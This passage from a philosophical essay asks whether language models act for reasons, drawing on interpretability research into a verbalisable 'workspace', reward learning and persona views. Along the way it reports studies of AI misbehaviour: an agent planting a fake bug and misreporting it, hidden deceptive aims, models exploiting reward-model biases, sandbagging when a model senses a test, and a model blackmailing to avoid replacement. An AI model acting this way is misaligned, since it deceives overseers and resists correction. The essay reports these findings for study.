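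In all these experiments, the user tells the model what to do with its thoughts, whereas the tenant can choose her own topic. An experiment with less explicit instructions is a little closer to her case. The model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked beforehand for the next word, it gave an adjective, but the lens never showed "adjective". When it was asked beforehand for the next word's part of speech, the lens showed "adjective" while the model was still reading. The question had not named that concept, so the model must have selected it because the task required it.

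The poisoning in the dose case could become available in the same way, because the user's question makes it relevant. But the tenant can also notice halfway through that she has left something out, and start again with a longer list. None of the experiments tests whether a model can revise its selection during a pass.

### Two ways of using the same fact

A model that can use a fact flexibly may not always do so. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. They then swapped the model's representation of the true language for that of another language across the words of the question.

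After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the word for "hello", it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the team had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task, including the two that the swap did not affect.

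The swap covered only the question, so the model could still use the Spanish words in the passage to continue in Spanish. It could also have used them to name the language, but it followed the swapped representation instead. The two tasks therefore depend on different sources of information about the passage's language.

The other main experiment was about line length. To continue a text with lines of a regular width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. While the model simply continued eleven such passages, the lens showed essentially no numbers. In one passage, the team applied a swap at every position that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties, but the line break did not move.

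When the question asked for the length of a line in that passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt and the model answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65. When asked for only the first letter of the number, the model answered F, for a number in the forties, and S after the swap. It never wrote a number in this task, but numbers appeared at even more positions than when it reported the length.

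The model therefore routinely uses line length without going through the J-space, but it can bring the length into the J-space when it has to use it in a less usual way. Similarly, someone who walks downstairs every day adjusts her stride to the height of the steps, but she has to attend to the height to tell a carpenter what it is.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks automatic if they don't depend on the J-space, and suggest that this could serve as a definition of automatic processing in a language model. Automatic processing would then bypass the J-space by definition. The interesting finding is that the tasks divide roughly as we would expect them to in people. One exception is spotting a sentence in the wrong language, which many people would have to pay attention to do. The team chose tasks for which the division seemed clear, and they admit that they can't predict which other tasks will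 depend on the J-space.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the rest of the network can do alone by removing the ten strongest lens directions from the record at each position, across a band of layers. They kept directions for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The same removal changed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less.

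The team also tested the model on fourteen tasks. Even with the widest band, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, tell whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. But its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact.

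The results for school mathematics bear most directly on deliberation. Without its J-space, the model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think that written steps hold intermediate results the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. If so, silent reasoning and written reasoning serve some of the same functions.

Any kind of damage may reduce performance more on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the removal experiments could exaggerate the difference between two kinds of processing. The swaps are better evidence because they produce the specific answers the researchers predicted.

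The dose case is a multiple-choice question about a well-known danger, which is close to one of the tasks the model could still do without its J-space, so it might still answer B. Researchers could check this and then try the flood version, in which calling the poisons specialist is the better choice. If the model without its J-space got the original question right but failed the new one, that would suggest that its ordinary answer is a practised response to overdoses, much like the driver's braking, and that it needs the J-space only to adapt that response.

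### The comparison with conscious access in people

Gurnee and colleagues designed their experiments around global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. In this theory, many specialized brain processes run in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, where all those processes can use it. A person can then talk about it, reason with it and act on it in new ways.

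In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed a neural version of global workspace theory, think the J-space resembles a global workspace in several respects. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activity, the model can report its contents, and flexible tasks depend on it much more than routine ones do. The J-space is also unusually well connected. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns as ordinary patterns, according to Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

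Dehaene and Naccache call some of the lens readings "clear indicators of access to a covert deliberation space", for example when a model recognizes fabricated search results as fake but does not mention it. They mean that the model can select information and make it available for flexible use. That is an important part of deliberation. Another part is the ability to continue until the matter is settled, as the tenant can, and the comparison with the brain is weakest here.

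The brain's recurrent loops, which a forward pass lacks, can keep a thought active for as long as the person needs it. Dehaene and Naccache mention that this difference is reduced because successive layers can do some of what successive moments do in the brain, and because a model that keeps writing feeds its own words back into the network. But a forward pass has a limited number of layers, and a model allowed to write only one letter has no earlier words of its own to feed back.

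The difference in capacity between the model and human working memory is less serious than the raw counts imply. The lens typically finds about 25 active tokens at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But many of the tokens overlap in meaning. For instance, after the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer. The model can also use attention to retrieve what it worked out at earlier positions, so it has less need than a person to hold everything at once.

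Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, are more cautious. They think the experiments strongly support the claim that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form what they call a unified stream, in which thoughts compete for limited room and influence which thoughts come next. No one has shown, either, that models have the separate specialized modules that the traditional theory describes.

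Whether the computation forms a unified stream matters for deliberation. Suppose "danger" raises the score of B through one circuit and "feels fine" raises the score of A through another. Both would affect the answer without the model comparing them. A tenant who deliberates does more than add up separate influences, because the low rent changes what she thinks about the long commute.

There is some evidence of such a stream. Butlin and colleagues point out that multi-step reasoning requires earlier contents to shape later ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested how a model handles ambiguity by replacing one word in a sentence with a mixture of the internal codes for two countries. Early layers represented both countries roughly in proportion to the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity was usually close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch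 between them. This resembles how the brain settles on one interpretation of an unclear image. But nobody has yet explained how information gets into the J-space, so it is hard to say how much its contents compete.

A pass that draws on the J-space is therefore unlike recognizing a face, because the model can combine what it has worked out in new ways and use it for whatever the task requires. But the model can't choose to continue the pass, and so far we have little evidence that it directs the process itself. This makes the pass closer to a quick inference than to deliberation. A looser definition could count any flexible use of considerations in steps as deliberation. The driver would then probably also be deliberating in the half second before she brakes, since she goes from seeing the ball to expecting a child, and from that to braking. Under either definition, this gives us no reason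 to treat the model differently from her.

### Training a model on reflections it never writes

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, then training it to say something different when asked should also change how it behaves when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took ten thousand tasks from the environments used to train Anthropic's models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut it off at a random point. They then asked it a reflective question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. To produce a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had it apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They removed the principles before training, leaving the task, the question and the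 reflection. They trained the model only on the words of the reflection, so it never practised behaving honestly in the task itself.

In the first test, the model continued 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The user asked for a brief progress report. Another model graded each report from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for explicitly presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training, although the model wrote no reflection during the test.

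Before the trained model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often than it had in the untrained model, which may explain the improvement. When the team removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22 and the untrained model's stayed at 0.25, so the removal undid about five sixths of the improvement.

The second test used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risks to earn higher fees. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, a larger improvement than in the first test, but removing 63 ethical and reflective words undid less of it. The trained model's score rose to 0.23 and the untrained model's to 0.48. The gap was still 0.25, about three quarters of its original size, so most of the improvement must have come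 from something other than those words.

The result is relevant to reasons that a model could state but doesn't. The weakest version of the reflective view requires only that a person could endorse her reason, though she might endorse one that never influenced her action. The team trained only what the model would say if asked, but the model's behaviour also changed when nobody asked, partly through representations of the same words. Similarly, a trainee pharmacist who has to justify her decisions to a supervisor every evening may start to decide differently during the day because she already has those justifications in mind.

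Nanda thinks the experiment reveals little about the J-space in particular, since several theories of how models work could have predicted its result. He also worries about other experiments in which researchers remove the directions for certain words and then let the model write freely. Removing a word's direction may simply make the model less likely to write that word, which then affects what it writes next. In this experiment too, a model that is less able to write the word "honestly" may be less likely to begin a confession, even if honesty played no part in its silent reasoning.

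Even if the original interpretation is right, the reasons a model would give for an answer may not be the ones that led to it. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. A model's explanations may be more reliable when it reasoned with the J-space than when it used a practised routine. To test this, researchers could compare how accurately a model explains answers that change under a swap and answers that don't.

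### Is a line break done for a reason?

The line breaks are a good test of whether an automatic response can be done for a reason. The model breaks a line because few characters are left, which is a reason to break it, at least for someone who wants even lines. But while the model writes, the count does not enter the representations it can report or reason with.

Similarly, a typist at a manual typewriter pushes the carriage back near the end of each line while thinking only about what her employer is dictating. If he asks why she did it just then, she can say she was running out of room. Most people would accept this as her reason, even though she hadn't been thinking about the margin.

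If acting for a reason requires an episode of reflection, neither she nor the model meets the condition. Boghossian could say that she tacitly takes the lack of room as a reason to start a new line. This is harder to say of the model, because a tacit taking that never reaches the J-space would be hard to distinguish from a mere mechanism. The model has a stronger claim to act for a reason if it only has to be able to endorse the consideration when asked, because it can report the length of a line. But the question brings the count into the J-space, so the report doesn't show that the count was there when the model broke the line.

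Arpaly and Schroeder require neither reflection nor awareness, so on their account an automatic response can still be made for a reason. They would ask whether the count causes the line break because a break makes sense. We could test this by telling the model that the user's screen wraps text automatically and that extra breaks would spoil the layout. If the model stopped breaking lines, its response would depend on what line breaks are for. If it kept breaking them, the response would look more like what Ryle calls a drilled habit. Railton's account of habit would give the same results, because it depends on what a person is sensitive to now.

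On Frankfurt's account, the model has more opportunity for guidance here than in the dose case, because it writes line by line and can make corrections as it goes. Researchers could insert a line that is much too long and see whether the next one returns to the usual width. If it did, that would be some evidence of guidance, though Frankfurt would still want the correction to belong to the model as a whole.

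The swap that failed to move the line break shows that the break does not depend on the count in the J-space. Those who look for the right kind of causal chain also need to find the representation on which the break does depend. If changing that representation moved the break by a matching number of characters, the break would pass Bishop's and Peacocke's tests. It could pass them without any deliberation, as the typist's movement presumably does.

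If the typist acts for a reason even though her action is automatic, then the model's line break being automatic doesn't show that the model lacks a reason. Someone who denies that the model acts for a reason would have to point to something else that the typist has and the model lacks, such as a wish for a tidy page.

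## Whether a language model has the aims that reasons require

The typist pushes back the carriage because she wants a tidy page. If she didn't care how the page looked, running out of room would give her no reason to start a new line. Likewise, in the dose case, the danger to the flatmate is a reason to recommend hospital only given some aim. Someone who wanted her dead could infer the same danger from the 8,000 mg and recommend letting her sleep. So even if a model works out that she may be poisoned and uses this to choose B, the danger is its reason only if the model has an aim that the danger bears on.

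Some philosophers, such as Thomas Nagel, think that a belief can move people to act without any earlier desire. But Nagel accepts that someone who acts to prevent a danger thereby wants to prevent it, so even on his view, acting for a reason requires an aim. Philosophers disagree about what having an aim requires, and language models meet some of their standards but not others.

### Desire and the reward signal

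In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder noted that people usually pursue what they want, enjoy getting it and learn from getting it. He argued that only the connection with learning makes a state a desire. On his theory, a person wants something for its own sake if her brain treats it as a reward. Her brain does this when representing the thing as having come about helps produce the signal that drives reward learning. He and Arpaly rely on this theory in *In Praise of Desire*.

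The theory doesn't mention language or reflection, and it doesn't make pleasure essential, so a machine could in principle have desires. Companies also commonly use reinforcement learning in post-training. The model writes an answer, a scoring system gives it a number, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a simple version, the change is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

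Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $r$ for the answer's score and $b$ for the average score of answers to that prompt. The last term gives the change in the weights that would most increase the answer's probability. If the average is 0.5, training makes B more likely when it scores 0.9 and A less likely when it scores 0.1.

On Schroeder's theory, the model seems to have the results of reward learning without a desire for safety, even if safety has the same role in this training as food has in a rat's. When a trainer gives a dog a biscuit, the dog's own brain treats the biscuit as a reward. In post-training, the score usually comes from a separate system and goes straight to the algorithm, so nothing in the network has to treat anything as a reward. Developers also usually stop this training before they release the model, so when the user asks about his flatmate, nothing that happens to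 her could produce a reward signal in the model.

This may be too strict. If a drug blocked the driver's reward learning for an hour, she would surely still want to avoid hitting children. Schroeder could answer that the drug interrupts a system she has, whereas the released model has no such system. But some designs come closer to having one. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a language model judges which answers are better. If a model judged its own answers and kept learning from those judgments after release, there would be a much stronger case that it had desires.

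### Butlin on learning from consequences

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system that has stopped learning can still have goals, as long as the right kind of learning produced its behaviour. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state that indicates something about its surroundings. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned by comparing its labels with the correct ones and doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to an output's consequences.

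His main example is Q-learning, which a 2015 system used to learn Atari games. The system estimates the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $Q(s, a)$. After each action, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of the best next action, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening a door earns no points but leads to a room worth 10, and that the current estimate for opening it is 2. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error is $0 + 9 - 2 = 7$, so the system raises its estimate. It comes to open the door because of what lies behind it. AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

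For the same reason, Butlin denies that models trained only to predict text are agents. Reinforcement learning can change this. When a model learns to solve mathematics problems in steps, its first step receives no reward by itself, but becomes more likely because of the answer it leads to. Millière and Buckner, who discuss a later paper by Butlin, think that many systems built on language models arguably meet his standard for agency.

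The one-letter answer is harder to classify because nothing follows it. If the model learned to answer such questions by giving one letter and receiving one score, its task was like choosing between slot machines with different payouts. Butlin thinks a system can do that without being an agent, since its choices don't change its situation. Learning longer tasks might still have made the model an agent, but he points out that not everything an agent produces is an action. The answer "B" would be an action only if training on those longer tasks helped to produce it, perhaps by teaching the model to look after users over a whole conversation.

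The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* argues more generally that training a system with reinforcement learning is not strong evidence that the result is an agent. Developers may use the method only because they cannot easily supply the right outputs themselves, as when they want a simulated robot to do a backflip. Butlin also accepts a surprising implication of his view. If engineers trained a second system to copy an agent's behaviour by showing it the correct outputs, the copy would not be an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to consequences.

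If the two systems were language models that ended up with identical weights, the danger to the flatmate would play the same role in both forward passes, and it would be odd if only one model had a reason to answer B. Butlin can reply that a thing's history often determines what it is *for*, as with the heart. That is plausible for functions but less so for Davidson's "because", since the same causes are at work in both passes.

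Butlin also distinguishes having goals from having desires. As Millière and Buckner report, he thinks a system with desires uses its goals in practical reasoning and has learned a coherent set of them. Most language agents don't meet this standard because designers specify their goals. But people also get many of their goals from evolution and their parents, so the origin of a goal may matter less than how well it fits with the others.

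Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. A forward pass might include such a search, since Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a transformer trained on chess looks several moves ahead. To find such a search in the dose case, researchers would have to show that the model represents what would happen to the flatmate under each option, as well as the danger she is in now.

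### What best explains the behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" that, on this view, attitudes depend on patterns in behaviour as a whole rather than on particular internal states. Goldstein and Lederman take this approach in "What Does ChatGPT Want?".

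This standard is the most favourable to the model. If we assume the model wants to give sound advice, we can predict it will answer B for 8,000 mg and A for 1,000 mg, and that it will recommend the poisons specialist if a flood has cut off the hospital. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, note that people reliably describe models as answering questions, and argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions.

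In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, by contrast, that a model's words would have meaning only if the model had the right kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are correct, B isn't a recommendation, so the danger can't be the model's reason for making one. Cappelen and Dever start from the claim that models answer questions, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject, so neither argument is likely to convince the other side.

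Interpretationists also have to choose between aims that explain the same behaviour. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people converse for reasons, which depend on what they want. He suggests that a model may want only to play a "chat game" by making suitable contributions to a conversation. If "suitable" means what people typically say, the answer B counts against this suggestion, because many people wrongly think that Tylenol is very safe. But if the word means what a helpful expert would say, wanting to play the game and wanting to help lead to the same answer in nearly every case. An interpretationist would then have to prefer the simpler explanation or accept that there is no fact about which aim the model has.

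### Are a model's preferences coherent?

An aim can explain a set of choices only if they fit together. If a model preferred apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, no single ranking could explain all three choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested for coherence in "Utility Engineering" by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They assumed that the value a model places on an outcome varies randomly around an average, so that

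$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average value, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a number. If $x$ is worth 1 more than $y$ on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better, and the researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Some of these values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than lives in others.

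Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in "Randomness, Not Representation" that small details of how researchers ask such questions can strongly affect the results. When they allowed GPT-4o to be neutral between lives in different countries, it mostly was. Forcing a choice can make a slight effect of wording or order look like a value. The user in the dose case also forces a choice by demanding one letter.

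Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment where some choices carried penalties or rewards. The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, though more so in some models than in others, and their answers to a questionnaire about wellbeing changed when the researchers reworded it. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a welfare assessment of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which found that Claude consistently avoided activities that could contribute to real-world harm. Anthropic published this assessment of its own product, but Eleos AI, an outside organization, carried out part of it.

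A model can have an aim in the dose case without having a coherent ranking of every outcome. Most people would contradict themselves if they had to compare 500 outcomes in pairs, but they would still want their flatmates to live. A more relevant test is whether a model's choices about people in danger stay the same when researchers change the wording, reverse the order of the options or allow it not to choose.

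### Goals of the system's own

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a standard for agency that depends on where a system's goals come from. They define agents as systems that things can be up to. What is up to an agent depends on its abilities, surroundings and history, and its actions change these. Every autonomous system pursues goals that a designer or nature gave it, but an agent also develops new goals from its experience. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to open any object it finds.

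Van Lier's earlier paper, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, describes an agent's behaviour as only partly predictable. We know roughly what a friend will do but can't foresee everything, because her life has made her an individual. A model that samples from probabilities is also only partly predictable, but van Lier asks whether the patterns we predict are the model's own or just those of the people it learned to imitate. She also asks whether an agent must be able to choose not to respond, which the model in the strict version of the dose case cannot do.

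Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the models of 2024 are not yet agents, because people still decide what the models learn and what they use it for. Both see more promise in the "generative agents" of Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023), which are simulated townspeople that store memories and revise their plans. A system that carried its own notes from task to task might come closer to the standard, but the answer in the dose case does not draw on any such notes.

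The driver's goal when she brakes isn't new or individual either, since almost everyone wants to avoid hitting children. Van Lier could reply that the driver is an agent because she has developed other goals. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates the question of whether a system can act at all from whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action. He thinks that when we are unsure what kind of system we are dealing with, we have to settle the first question before the second. If he is right, a model that failed van Lier's standard could not have a reason for B. But researchers tested how apes choose between cups without first settling whether apes are agents, and they learned about the apes' agency partly from those choices.

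### The aims of a character

Language models learn from text by people with very different beliefs and aims. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) proposes that to predict such text, a model infers what the writer is trying to communicate and continues from there, in effect simulating an agent. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) similarly describe chatbots as playing roles. On this view, any aims belong to the character the model plays, and post-training makes that character a helpful assistant by default.

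This explains why a model's aims can seem to change during a conversation. If the user asks it to play a careless flatmate, it may answer A for 8,000 mg even though its weights have not changed. A different character is speaking, so we need not conclude that the assistant has stopped caring about safety.

But post-training also seems to make the assistant more than one role among many. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-space of a post-trained model flags its replies as "fictional" when it plays a character other than Claude, so the model distinguishes its usual character from the others. This could be a sign that the assistant's aims are the model's own, or it could just reflect how often training used that character.

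### What post-training changes

The same researchers compared what a model represents before and after post-training. While reading a user's message that describes an overdose, the post-trained model has "unsafe" and "dangerous" in its J-space, but the base model does not. Neither word helps much in predicting the next token, which at that stage is still part of the user's message.

The base model may well contain the information that overdoses are dangerous. Post-training makes the danger come up before anyone asks about it, as we would expect if the model had become concerned with safety. But noticing something doesn't reveal an aim, since a worried parent and a burglar may both notice an open window. To find the model's aim, we have to know whether it uses the information to choose whichever option would reduce the danger.

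The researchers also looked at a model with a hidden objective. Its training had disposed it to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during post-training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even on unrelated prompts. In another model, disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

Behaviour is better evidence of an aim than words that appear everywhere, which might just be left over from the training text. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a similar hidden objective, partly on documents that described many biases of reward models. The model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because, according to the documents, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. It also exploited some biases that were described in the documents but that it had never been trained to exploit. An aim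 of getting high scores from reward models, combined with what the model had learned about them, can explain this, but a habit of adding chocolate can't.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether researchers can tell beliefs, desires and intentions apart by examining internal states alone. "Unsafe" could be part of a belief that the flatmate is in danger, a wish to protect her or an intention to warn the user. The aim may not correspond to any word in the J-space. It may be a lasting tendency in the weights to favour whatever makes people safer, just as the driver can want to protect children all day without thinking about them until she sees a ball.

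Such a tendency may also depend on whether the model takes the situation to be real. Post-trained models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" then appear in the J-space. When the workspace researchers removed these words from the J-space, the model showed some harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. A model that recommends hospital for an obviously invented flatmate might therefore behave differently if it took her to be real.

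### Fear and desperation

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions and recorded the typical pattern of activity for each emotion. In a test that closely resembles the dose case, as the amount of Tylenol a user reported taking increased, the pattern for "afraid" just before the model replied became stronger and the pattern for "calm" became weaker.

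Changing these patterns can also change what the model chooses. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities, some appealing and some repugnant. Strengthening the pattern for a positive emotion while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity. In a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made it do so more often. In the dose case, researchers could test whether weakening the "afraid" pattern reduces B's lead over A.

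None of this shows that the model feels anything. The patterns also respond to the emotions of characters in stories, so the "afraid" pattern might represent how anyone would feel about an overdose. And the patterns mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, not a lasting mood. A brief pattern is not a standing aim, but the model would have something much more like one if it reliably produced the pattern when someone was in danger and chose accordingly.

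### Whose reason would it be?

If the danger is a reason for answering B, what has that reason might be the forward pass, the network or the assistant. The forward pass is the least plausible candidate. It includes the inference and produces the probabilities, but it lasts only a moment. The driver also brakes within a moment, and we attribute the reason to her rather than to the half-second in which she brakes. Her concern for children existed before the ball appeared and continues afterwards.

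The network lasts longer, and its weights store any standing tendencies. But the same weights also produce the careless flatmate who answers A, and villains in other conversations. An aim that covered all of this would have to be something like portraying whichever character fits the text. The network's reason for answering B would then be that the assistant would say it, and the danger would matter only because it matters to the assistant. Similarly, an actor playing a doctor says "take her to hospital" because it is her line. But what the actor does when she isn't acting shows that she has aims of her own, such as pleasing the audience. We have no comparable evidence that the network aims to portray characters. Inferring this aim merely from its training to continue text would be close to the redescription fallacy.

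The danger fits the assistant's aims best, since the assistant is supposed to care about people's safety. If the representation of danger that makes sense of the assistant's answer also causes the letter, the assistant's reason has an effect. The assistant would then resemble a nurse who began by imitating her senior colleagues and now looks after patients in her own right. One could object that the assistant is a character, and that a character's reasons have no effects. Sherlock Holmes may accuse a man because of the mud on his boots, but Conan Doyle wrote the accusation for reasons of his own. In the dose case, however, there may be no separate author who works out what the assistant should say.

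We can't assume this of every model that behaves like a caring assistant. The model with the hidden objective might also infer that the flatmate is in danger, but recommend hospital because it expects reward models to score cautious advice highly. It would then give the same letter, but its reason would be the score it expected.
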